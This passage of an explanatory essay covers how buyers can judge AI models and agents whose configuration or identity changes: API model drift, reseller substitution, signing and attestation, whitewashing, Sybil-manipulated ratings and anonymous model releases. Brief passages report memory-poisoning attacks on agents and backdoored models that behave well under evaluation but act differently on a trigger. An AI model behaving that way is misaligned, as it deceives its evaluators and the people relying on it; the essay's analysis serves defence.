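Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints (about 15%). The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of these changes may not have affected users. It also requires endpoints to return the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the probabilities and reports trying it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. The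 method searches for prompts whose answers change noticeably when the model is altered even slightly.

A system can also behave differently with the same weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Users could not have predicted any of them from Grok's earlier record.

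A customer who buys access through an unofficial reseller may not get the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three such services by comparing their answers with the typical response patterns of known models. Eleven failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions correctly through the official service, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check suggests a substitute model but does not prove it. Customers who did get a substitute may blame Google for another model's mistakes.

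The argument is strongest for the agent whose prompt and tools change every day. Suppose it handles 400 sessions a day without a failure. If a buyer treats each day's configuration as a new agent, only the latest day's sessions count, so the highest plausible failure rate is 3/400, or 0.75%. That bound is still 0.75% after a year, when the agent has handled 146,000 sessions without a failure.

This treatment is too strict if most changes are trivial. A new instruction about how to write dates should hardly affect the value of earlier sessions, but permission to make payments might make them almost irrelevant. It would make sense to discount a record according to the size of each change, whereas Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor discounts old feedback even if the system hasn't changed. But the buyer would then need to know what changed, and the operator may not publish this or even know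 it. For example, Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

Most of the agents in a 2025 survey relied on just three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so competing agents may differ mainly in the parts that are easiest to change.

### Judging the principal instead

People can judge businesses whose parts keep changing. A restaurant can replace its cooks and its menu and still keep a useful reputation, because the owner chooses the replacements and loses customers if the food gets worse. Buyers could likewise judge an agent by its principal, even if the agent cannot remember past dealings or fear consequences, as long as the principal can.

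Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's hosted services, whose operators can bear the consequences, and that companies have reputations because shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company misbehaves. But they argue that the connection between agents and people will weaken. When agents delegate to other agents through long chains, the person held responsible may have little understanding of what happened or control over it. Eventually there may be nobody to punish, for example when one agent creates another or when someone abandons an agent that keeps running. They cite experimental agents on blockchains that control their own wallets, and believe agents in general are heading this way.

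The examples show that agents without principals are possible, but not how common they will become. A buyer can refuse to deal with them, although that may be hard if they are much cheaper. In a long chain, a principal can have a reason to be careful even without controlling every step. A builder who has to pay for a subcontractor's mistakes will choose subcontractors carefully, and a company that is held responsible for its agent's helpers has a similar incentive. This incentive disappears if the company cannot find out anything about the helpers before the agent hires them.

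According to *Tempting the Agent*, a platform that knows the accountable principal can exclude it, keep its transaction history and make it verify its payment details. The principal may also face legal liability. If the platform doesn't know the principal, it can demand a deposit instead, but this also makes honest work more expensive.

Hu and colleagues discuss another remedy, the "algorithmic corporation" proposed by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. People would own such a company and AI systems would run it, so every agent would have an owner who could be sued. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but argue that it changes who is liable without giving the agent itself a reputation. Liability may be enough for a buyer who wants compensation or wants the owner to be careful.

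A buyer can judge the principal only if it knows who the principal is now, and owners can transfer ERC-8004 identities to someone else. The maker of Crouton Alpha presumably has a record, but the firm with the supplier contracts cannot look it up without a name. Even a known principal's record mostly shows how it has behaved across its products, and whether a laboratory's record carries over to its next model is a separate question.

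### Checking that the system is the same

A firm that downloads a model can protect itself by pinning the version, which means setting its software to fetch one particular saved state of the files. If a stranger takes over the author's name and uploads different files, the request should fail instead of fetching them. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that firms scan sensitive models and keep their own copies, which stay the same if the original changes. A firm that uses a hosted model has only the provider's promise that a pinned version will not change.

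A developer can also sign the weights by using a private key to produce a code for the files. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. Someone who took over DentalAI's account could sign a new model, but not with DentalAI's key, so the check works only if users know which key to expect.

A valid signature shows who signed something, but not whether it is good. GitHub labels signed code "Verified" after checking that the signer's email address belongs to the account. If GitHub issued that address and the user later changes username, the old code loses the label, even though neither the code nor its author has changed.

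An agent's buyer needs assurance about its whole configuration. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes Binding Agent ID, a design that links the responsible user or organisation to the agent's code and to a record for later accountability. The operator signs a summary of every update. The design uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, so an operator need not publish all of the agent's code. In tests, checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second, but generating one took roughly 39 to 48 seconds. That delay may be acceptable before a large payment, but not before each of an agent's many small actions.

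An attestation can mislead if nobody checks the system while it is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identity, earns a high reputation and then secretly swaps the model. Some registries store a hash of the model, confirmed by an outside issuer. But an attacker who compromises the issuer can get the new model confirmed too, and without a check on the running agent, the swap would go undetected. The proposed remedy includes comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the claimed model.

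Someone also has to decide which changes require a new attestation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to announce "material changes", such as fine-tuning or capability upgrades, and asks organisations that deploy agents to renew their credentials when the agent or its underlying model changes. Hu and colleagues would go further and reset an agent's reputation after any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory, though they admit that the right level of detail is unsolved. An agent that takes notes would lose its reputation after each job if every new memory counted as a change, but a check limited to the weights would have missed all three Grok incidents.

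Their other proposals, monitoring and automatic intervention, could limit the harm from an agent with no record. But the buyer would then have to judge whoever writes the specification and runs the monitor.

None of these checks shows that the system behaves well. A harmful model can have an unchanged hash and a valid signature from its developer. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved well during evaluation but behaved differently when a particular trigger appeared, even after safety training meant to remove that behaviour. Such a model could pass every identity check and have a clean record until someone used the trigger.

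Keeping a system the same can also preserve its faults. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers sometimes modify a model because people have found new ways around its safeguards. A firm that has pinned the old version may then have to choose between a model with a long record and a known weakness, and a repaired model with hardly any record.

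## New names that escape a bad record or invent supporters

An operator can also escape a bad record by keeping the same system and changing its name, which is called whitewashing. Under the beta formula, this benefits any agent whose score has fallen below a newcomer's. A marketplace can remove the incentive by giving newcomers a lower starting score, but this also penalizes honest newcomers.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick ask whether a community can avoid this. They describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where members discovered that a girl who had been talking to them for months was an impostor. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies. Many stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

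### Why free names make newcomers pay

In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. The table shows what a member earns from one meeting.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Member cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Member cheats | 2 | 0 |

Cheating always earns 1 more than cooperating, but two cooperators do better than two cheats. After each period, a share α of the members leaves and the same number of new ones joins. Everyone can see each name's history, but not who is using the name.

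If names are permanent, the community can trust newcomers. Members cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. A member who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so cheating leaves anyone who is likely to stay worse off.

If members can change names freely, a cheat can keep the gain, pick a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The community could respond by punishing everybody, with all members cheating from then on after any act of cheating. In theory this threat keeps everyone honest even when names are easy to change, but in practice one malicious member or one mistake would destroy all cooperation. A temporary punishment doesn't solve the problem either, because in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

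The remaining option is to make newcomers pay dues. When a veteran with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats. Anyone who abandons a bad name has to pay these dues again. Let *q* be the share of periods in which veterans collect them. A member who cheats gains 1 and is still around in the next period with probability 1 − α, now as a newcomer. Meeting a veteran then costs this member 2. Meeting another newcomer costs 1, because a veteran would have collected dues in that meeting. In a large community where mistakes are rare, cheating doesn't pay if

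(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, so *q* ≥ 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

If a tenth of the members leave each period, veterans have to collect dues in about 58% of periods, and the average member earns 0.95 per period instead of 1. If a fifth leave, the figures are 69% and 0.89. Suspicion therefore lowers average earnings most in communities with many newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better. Their proof covers large communities that lose less than 30% of their members each period and where mistakes are rare but do happen. Veterans must earn sufficiently more than newcomers on average, or someone would cheat and come back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this difference is for veterans to cheat newcomers. The newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the gap widens by 3 while the community loses only 1.

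In practice, dues are usually less harsh. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. Among traders of cards for the game *Magic*, the person without a reputation sends their card first and risks getting nothing back. An unknown AI developer could pay its dues by charging less than its costs. Crouton Alpha is free, but its provider receives users' data in return, so it may not be giving anything up.

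The proof applies only where names cost nothing, and Friedman and Resnick also consider ways to make them expensive, such as charging an entry fee for each name. But because members differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor but honest people, as well as those who only want to look around.

They prefer names that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues one name per person for each community, such as a marketplace or a set of support groups. It uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a document without seeing the contents, so even the intermediary doesn't know which name belongs to whom. People can still join under an ordinary name, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who refuses to commit to a single one. Members can trust newcomers with a once-only name from the start, because those newcomers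 can't shed a bad record.

An operator can make any number of AI agents, so the once-only name would have to belong to the principal. This works well if the principal is a person. If it is a company, the intermediary also has to find out who owns it, because otherwise the same people could register ten companies and apply for ten names.

### When cheating pays

The dues that a community needs depend on how much a cheat can take. Suppose that an agent earns 10 per period and values income one period later at 95% of income now. If it cheats, it has to restart under a new name and earns nothing for the next five periods. The loss is

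10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 43

An agent that can steal more than 43 on top of its usual income therefore makes a net gain. To deter a theft of 100 by dues alone, buyers would have to refuse new names for 15 periods, and honest newcomers would have to go without income for just as long. If a platform knows the principal and can exclude it permanently, the loss rises to 190, and honest newcomers don't have to wait.

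The example assumes that the amount an agent can steal has nothing to do with its reputation. In practice, customers entrust more to an agent with a good name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli build a model around this connection. They describe a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1: a score, which measures how good the feedback is, and maturity, which measures how much recent evidence supports the score. In their simulations, the amount of business that an agent attracts is

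business = √(score × maturity)

An agent with a score of 0.9 attracts business of 0.3 when its maturity is 0.1, and business of 0.9 when its maturity is 0.9.

In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the business entrusted to it and starts again under a new identity. In the main simulations, the fee is 6% of the business and a thief can take 70%. Restarting costs 0.05, and the new identity begins with a score and maturity of 0.01. An honest agent also decides how much effort to make, since better work costs more but improves its score.

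Reputation affects this choice in two ways, because an agent with a better one has more future fees to lose but also more to steal. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent cares about the future. The model is simplest when reputations change so slowly that the agent can treat its own as fixed. Stealing then becomes more attractive as reputation grows if

share that can be stolen > fee / (1 − discount factor)

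The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so temptation grows with reputation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value is 1.2, which is more than 0.7, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

The next table applies the model's formulas to an agent whose score and discount factor are both 0.9. The last two rows add a deposit, equal to 10% of the business, that the agent forfeits if it steals. Tying up this money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period.

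| Maturity | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.540 | 0.585 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.513 | 0.495 |

Without a deposit, the agent with the short record stays honest and the one with the long record steals, so a buyer who picked the agent with more evidence behind its score would choose the wrong one. A long record isn't bad evidence in general, but a buyer should compare the amount at stake with what the agent would lose by stealing, especially if its owner may not plan to stay in business for long.

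In the model by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, stealing was generally attractive in fewer situations when agents had to restart from almost nothing afterward than when they kept their name and part of their record. Whitewashing helps a cheat only if the new name is worth more than the old one after the theft. A marketplace that lets a thief keep a high count of past jobs, with one bad review at the end, may do more harm than one that makes thieves start again at the bottom.

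### Deposits and limits for new agents

In the table, a deposit of 10% is enough to keep both agents honest. But it also makes honest work less profitable, because the agent could have used the money elsewhere. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli show that a larger deposit never makes an honest agent work harder and may reduce its effort. The reward for good work is more business, which is worth less if it requires a larger deposit. They therefore advise marketplaces to require only as much as is needed to prevent theft. Paying interest on deposits would also reduce the cost to honest agents.

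A larger deposit can make stealing more tempting for agents with a lot of business if it ties up money they could have used very profitably. Under the model's assumptions, this never leads an honest agent to steal when reputations change very slowly. The model doesn't cover deposits so expensive that honest work becomes unprofitable, and nobody has tested it on data from a real market.

Somebody also has to decide when an agent loses its deposit. Friedman and Resnick see this as the advantage of an entry fee, which needs no judge. The model in *Tempting the Agent* leaves the problem out by assuming that every thief pays the penalty. Suppose instead that a marketplace catches a share *d* of thefts, and that the agent loses its deposit and its future income only when caught. Theft doesn't pay if

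*d* × (deposit + lost income) ≥ gain from theft

With a gain of 100 and lost income of 43, the deposit has to be at least 57 if the marketplace catches every theft, and at least 357 if it catches one in four. A deposit from Crouton Alpha's provider would therefore do little to protect the supplier contracts, since a leak might never be discovered.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes graduated authority, which places agents with little trust under spending caps and compulsory oversight. This can be seen as another form of dues, because a new agent earns less until it has a record, and an established agent loses income if it has to start again. In the earlier example, if a new agent may take small jobs and earns 2 per period instead of nothing, an established agent loses about 34 by restarting instead of 43. Allowing small jobs is therefore easier on honest newcomers but deters restarting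 less.

Friedman and Resnick's proof implies that limiting newcomers to small jobs is wasteful, because nobody gets the benefit of the larger jobs they could have done. When a newcomer works for a low price instead, the customer gains part of what the newcomer loses. But this comparison is about members who would behave well if the incentives were right. Spending caps, unlike discounts, also limit the damage from agents that are incompetent or malicious whatever the incentives.

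Which early jobs suit a new agent depends on more than price. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes tasks by how easily the client can check the result, whether it can undo the effects, and how much sensitive information the agent needs. Checking a mathematical proof or drafting an email suits an agent that has earned little trust better than deleting a database or sending the email. Reading supplier contracts would be a poor first job even at a very low price, because the firm could check a sample of the answers but could not take back the information the provider had seen.

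Limits like these apply to each name, so an operator with many names can get around them. If a new agent can steal at most 20, an operator with a hundred new agents can steal 2,000.

### Many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many false identities to manufacture ratings, votes or vouches that make it look good or a rival look bad. Whitewashing requires only one new name at a time, which the actor uses to escape a bad record.

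John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered a network with no central authority to confirm identities. A computer on such a network can test whether two names belong to different machines by giving both a demanding calculation at the same time. But the calculation has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with a hundred times that machine's computing power can pass under a hundred names. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under any number of names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

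Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that a large class of reputation systems cannot make false names useless. They represented a community as a network in which each link records how much one member trusts another. A reputation function uses this network to give each member a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the members are, as when a site counts everyone's ratings by the same rules.

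In the proof, an attacker with a low score creates a false account for every member of the community and links the false accounts to each other in the same way as the real ones. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function must give each false account the same score as the original, so the attacker owns an account that scores as high as the most respected member's. The attack fails only against useless symmetric functions that give everybody the same score.

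The proof shows that an attack exists, but not that it would be cheap or go unnoticed. If each account costs £1,000, copying a community of 10,000 members would cost £10 million. A community can also abandon symmetric scoring and calculate scores from the viewpoint of a member it already trusts, which is how trust metrics limit the influence of false accounts. But someone has to choose that member. A marketplace that treats all accounts equally depends for protection on the price of an account and its ability to spot false ones.

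### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

The ERC-8004 agent registry shows what can happen when new names are almost free. Anyone with a blockchain wallet can rate an agent, except its registered owner and operators, but the owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent, and they can attach almost any number and any label to a rating.

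The designers expected this problem. They warn readers in the specification not to average ratings from unknown reviewers, and the registry's summary function requires readers to choose which reviewers to count. Other services were supposed to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist, and that the ratings were too inconsistent to average anyway. Some reviewers used a scale from 0 to 5, some used 0 to 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

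Because ratings have no fixed scale, one rating can outweigh any number of others. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Using the median would prevent this, because an attacker would have to supply about half of all ratings to control it.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would help less than it might seem. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift the average to a target *t* is

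*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one perfect rating to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one was enough for the median agent on each of the three blockchains they studied, and that five or fewer were enough for 68% to 88% of agents. Few agents had enough ratings to make their average hard to change.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. A wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay for its first transaction, so someone who opens many wallets has to fund them. The researchers flagged reviewers as suspected Sybils if their first money traced back to the same source, not counting smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated each agent's reputation.

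| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without any valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most agents with a reputation got all of it from suspected reviewers. The suspicion rests only on shared funding, and a company or an exchange might have funded the first wallets of many unrelated people. Xiong and colleagues offer some supporting evidence. In the largest groups, reviewers moved through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels. This looks automated, but the reviews could also come from a monitoring service that checks whether agents are online.

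Paid praise alone doesn't explain the changes in the scores either. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. Some may have been trying to harm competitors or make the registry look busy. The study can't distinguish between these motives, and it doesn't show that anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

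Few of the ratings are evidence of a satisfied customer. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of them had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment customers would normally use to pay agents there. A buyer should therefore give these ratings hardly any weight, even if many of the flagged reviewers turn out to be innocent.

The incentive to buy a false rating also depends on how much it could earn. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is cheap by comparison, but there isn't much to steal. If agents on the registry start to handle larger sums, the reward will grow while the cost of a false rating stays the same.

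Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, limiting the influence of each principal rather than each wallet, and making a rating cost more when more money depends on it. With a payment requirement alone, an operator could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. Limits for each principal would be more effective, but the registry doesn't identify the principals. Identifying them by their source of funds could punish honest people who share one.

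### Fake stars on GitHub

False support also appears on sites that people use to choose ordinary software. GitHub users can star a project, and many people treat the star count as a sign of quality. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), He, Yang and colleagues looked for purchased stars by searching for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star or two, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. As with the registry, these patterns justify suspicion but don't prove that the support was fake.

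Most of the projects with suspected fake stars existed only briefly and spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Their owners didn't need a lasting reputation. They could use false accounts to make a new name look popular, then abandon it once someone noticed. Some longer-lived projects also seem to have bought stars to attract attention, but the fake stars brought in real ones for less than two months and later became a burden. Hugging Face similarly counts likes, which apparently helped the repository that imitated OpenAI look popular.

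A buyer can make such tricks less effective by looking for evidence that is harder to fake than a star count, such as a detailed bug report or a known company's published account of using the software. These take more work than giving a star, and they identify who wrote them.

### Why frontier laboratories are different

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can't easily take a new name. They have data centres and contracts, and their investors, staff, customers and regulators would know if they closed and reopened under another name. *Tempting the Agent* notes that a conventional firm that misbehaves also risks contractual penalties and lasting damage to its reputation. A laboratory's potential loss is closer to the 190 from permanent exclusion in the earlier example than to the 43 from a short restart.

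Newcomers' dues are therefore less necessary for a company of this kind. Its founders and investors have already put a large sum at risk, which works somewhat like a deposit. But this is a reason to expect good conduct only where misconduct would threaten the investment. The company may still behave badly if it expects nobody to find out or thinks customers don't care.

A laboratory whose own name is hard to replace can still release models under disposable names. It can release a model anonymously through a gateway, as the maker of Crouton Alpha has done, and claim it later only if users like it. If they don't, the failure never enters the laboratory's record. This resembles privately testing many variants on a leaderboard, and it makes the laboratory's named models look better than its work as a whole.

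A well-established name also does not protect a developer from Sybil attacks, because the false names belong to the raters. Someone who wants to promote or discredit a well-known laboratory's model can open free accounts as easily as someone promoting an unknown agent. A well-known company would have more to lose if it were caught buying praise, which gives it a reason not to try, but its admirers and rivals may not share that reason. A buyer who reads ratings of a famous model therefore still needs to know how hard it is to become a rater.

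## Judging a newcomer by the group it belongs to

A buyer with no reliable ratings for a developer may still know its group affiliation. For example, the developer may be a Chinese laboratory, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, or a member of a trade association. The buyer can use what it knows about similar members of the group as a starting estimate, then revise that estimate as the developer builds its own record.

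### Starting from the group's average

The beta formula starts everyone at 0.50, as though they already had one good and one bad dealing. A buyer who knows the newcomer's group can replace those two imaginary dealings with a larger number that matches the group's record. Let *g* be the group's success rate and *k* the number of dealings that its record should count for. If *s* of the newcomer's own *n* dealings went well, then

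estimate = (*kg* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*)

Suppose the group succeeds 90% of the time and the newcomer has succeeded in 3 trials out of 5. If members of the group are much alike, the buyer might set *k* at 50. The group's record counts as 45 successes and 5 failures, and the estimate is 48/55, or 87%. If members vary widely, *k* might be 5, and the estimate falls to 7.5/10, or 75%.

The right value of *k* depends on how far members' true success rates spread around the average. In the beta model, their standard deviation is

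√(*g*(1 − *g*) / (*k* + 1))

With *g* at 90%, a *k* of 50 corresponds to a spread of about 4 percentage points and a *k* of 5 to about 12. A buyer who has records for several members can estimate *k* from the spread among them, though short records differ partly by luck, which makes the members look more varied than they are.

The next table shows what happens if the newcomer keeps succeeding in 60% of its trials.

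| Trials | Successes | Estimate if members are much alike (*k* = 50) | Estimate if members vary widely (*k* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 50 | 30 | 75% | 63% |
| 500 | 300 | 63% | 60% |

Both estimates end up close to the newcomer's own rate, but a buyer who wrongly assumes that the group's members are very similar will overrate this newcomer for a long time.

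### Stereotypes in software

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs deal with one another, use the word "stereotype" for an estimate of a stranger's trustworthiness based on the features it shares with others. In 2010, Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed a way for agents to learn stereotypes. Their software looks for a rule that connects agents' features with how well dealings with them turn out, then applies the rule to strangers. Their *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013) also lets agents share stereotypes and use them to detect bias in the opinions they receive.

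StereoTrust, which Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011) describe in *Trust beyond reputation*, sorts agents into explicit groups instead. To choose which features to group them by, it first measures how mixed a set of agents is using entropy, which is 0 if all are honest or all are dishonest, and 1 if they are evenly split. A useful feature divides the set into groups that are less mixed. Suppose a buyer knows 100 developers, half of them honest. If half of the developers in every country are honest too, sorting by country doesn't reduce the entropy. If 45 of the 50 developers that publish security audits are honest, compared with 5 of the 50 that don't, sorting by audits reduces it from 1 to 0.47.

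StereoTrust then counts the buyer's own good and bad dealings with each group the newcomer belongs to, and applies the beta formula to the totals. If there are several groups, it averages their scores, weighting each by the number of dealings the buyer has had with that group. For example, a firm may have had 40 dealings with start-ups, of which 30 went well, and 10 with members of an association, of which 9 went well. A start-up that belongs to the association would score about 76%. The start-ups' record gets four fifths of the weight only because the firm has had more dealings with them, even if association membership better predicts how a dealing will go.

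Adding up a group's dealings also hides how much its members differ. A group may have a 90% success rate because every member fails 10% of the time, or because 90% of members never fail and the rest always do. StereoTrust would give a newcomer the same starting score in both cases. If the newcomer then fails one trial, the buyer should hardly change their opinion in the first case, but should expect the newcomer to fail every time in the second.

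Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, d-StereoTrust, which splits each group into members that have mostly served the buyer well and members that have not. It compares each subgroup's success rate with the rate other agents report for the newcomer, and gives more weight to the closer subgroup. If the subgroups succeed 95% and 40% of the time, and others report 84% for the newcomer, the better subgroup gets a weight of 0.8. The estimate is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, the same as the reported rate, so the group may add very little when such reports exist. If no other agent has dealt with the newcomer, the method uses the undivided group.

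In tests on the review site Epinions, StereoTrust compared favourably with methods that needed fuller histories. It judged reviewers by the product categories they usually wrote about, assuming that a music enthusiast will probably review a jazz album better than a video-game fan would. The Epinions results are mainly evidence about competence, and they can't show whether a company's country or its founders' careers predict its conduct equally well.

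### Guessing the maker of an anonymous model

StereoTrust assumes that the buyer can learn which groups a stranger belongs to from a profile that is hard to forge. Users of an anonymous model first have to guess which groups it belongs to.

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a named developer. A Reuters report in The Standard describes why many observers thought it was an early version of DeepSeek's next model, V4. Its profile listed about a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) of a million tokens, similar to what Chinese media expected of V4. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese and said its training data ended in May 2025, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. It would not identify its maker.

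In *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, Jungco (2026) reports that one engineer argued a model's reasoning style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect its training. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, found the speculation about DeepSeek understandable but objected that the model's architecture didn't fully match DeepSeek's known models.

A week after the model appeared, the phone and electric-car maker Xiaomi said it was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. By Xiaomi's count, it had already processed more than a trillion tokens. The profile page carried a notice that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. Users who accepted this because they trusted DeepSeek had been sending their data to Xiaomi.

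The observers correctly guessed that the model came from China, but they attributed it to DeepSeek instead of Xiaomi. Most of their clues would have fitted any large Chinese laboratory working on a similar model, so they were much better evidence that the model was Chinese than that DeepSeek had made it. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, used to work at DeepSeek, which might explain some of the resemblance, though nobody has shown that it does.

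A cautious buyer would have allowed for this doubt. If DeepSeek's models suit a task 90% of the time, other possible makers' models suit it 60% of the time, and the buyer is 70% sure that DeepSeek made the new model, the estimated chance that it suits the task is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%, or 81%. The basic version of StereoTrust uses only groups the stranger certainly belongs to, so it would have ignored DeepSeek's record.

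Another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August 2026. Guesses about its maker included Microsoft, Google, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI. Some of the technical clues were more specific this time. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that developers compared the model's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, with those of known models and found similarities to Z.ai's GLM family. *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that a deliberately faulty request returned an error message containing internal details that also suggested Z.ai.

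Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a preview of its GLM-5.3-Flash, and released the weights. The model's design would have been a poor guide to who made it. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* identifies components in the style of Kimi and DeepSeek, two other Chinese model families, alongside a scaled-down version of Z.ai's own earlier design. Laboratories copy each other's published methods, so models from different companies can be technically similar. An error message from the developer's servers is better evidence because a rival is less likely to produce it by accident.

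Before the disclosure, users had conflicting information about how their data would be handled. Politis notes that Ox Alpha's page on OpenRouter included a promise that the provider would keep prompts but not train on them, while the platform's general terms allowed wider use. OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, stated that the provider kept nothing. Knowing that Z.ai made the model would not have shown users which was true.

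These cases offer a starting estimate for Crouton Alpha, which is still anonymous. Politis lists four earlier anonymous models: Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha from Z.ai, Hunter Alpha from Xiaomi, and Owl Alpha from the technology group Meituan. All four came from established companies, so the beta formula would give a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that Crouton Alpha does too. But the list contains only models whose makers came forward, and a provider with something to hide is less likely to do so. Even an accurate figure would cover only the kind of company behind Crouton Alpha, while the firm with the supplier contracts wants to know what that company does with copies of them.

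### Shared reputations and free riders

A group's record can change when its members learn that others are relying on it. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains how individual incentives and a group's reputation affect each other. His earlier working paper (1993) defines a collective reputation as a reflection of members' average past behaviour. This reputation matters only because outsiders have an imperfect view of what each member does. Outsiders who saw everything could judge each member alone and ignore the group, but members would have no reason to protect the group's good name if outsiders saw nothing.

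The second possibility allows free riding, in which a member enjoys the group's reputation without paying to maintain it. Suppose that an association has 50 members, and that one of them saves £100,000 by leaving a security hole in its product. When customers discover that a member was careless, but not which one, the members together lose £1 million in business. If they share the loss equally, the careless member loses £20,000 and comes out £80,000 ahead. More generally, cheating pays if

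gain from cheating > group's total loss / number of members

A larger group with the same total loss therefore gives each member less reason to behave.

Tirole describes two ways a member can have something of its own to lose. Customers may learn enough about individual members to refuse to deal with a bad one, or the group may watch its members and expel those that behave badly. A car buyer doesn't know who built the car, but the manufacturer does and can dismiss careless workers, so the brand can be informative even though the buyer never judges individual employees. If the manufacturer couldn't tell who was careless either, it couldn't sustain a reputation for quality.

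### Country, former employer and association

A buyer can apply Tirole's reasoning to a group by asking whether it chooses its members, sees what they do and can expel them.

A country's laws apply to all its AI developers, so a developer's nationality can be useful evidence on questions the law decides, such as which government can order the company to hand over data. Nationality is much weaker evidence on matters each company decides for itself. Government testers have examined particular Chinese models, but a poor result for DeepSeek would not show that Xiaomi's model has the same fault.

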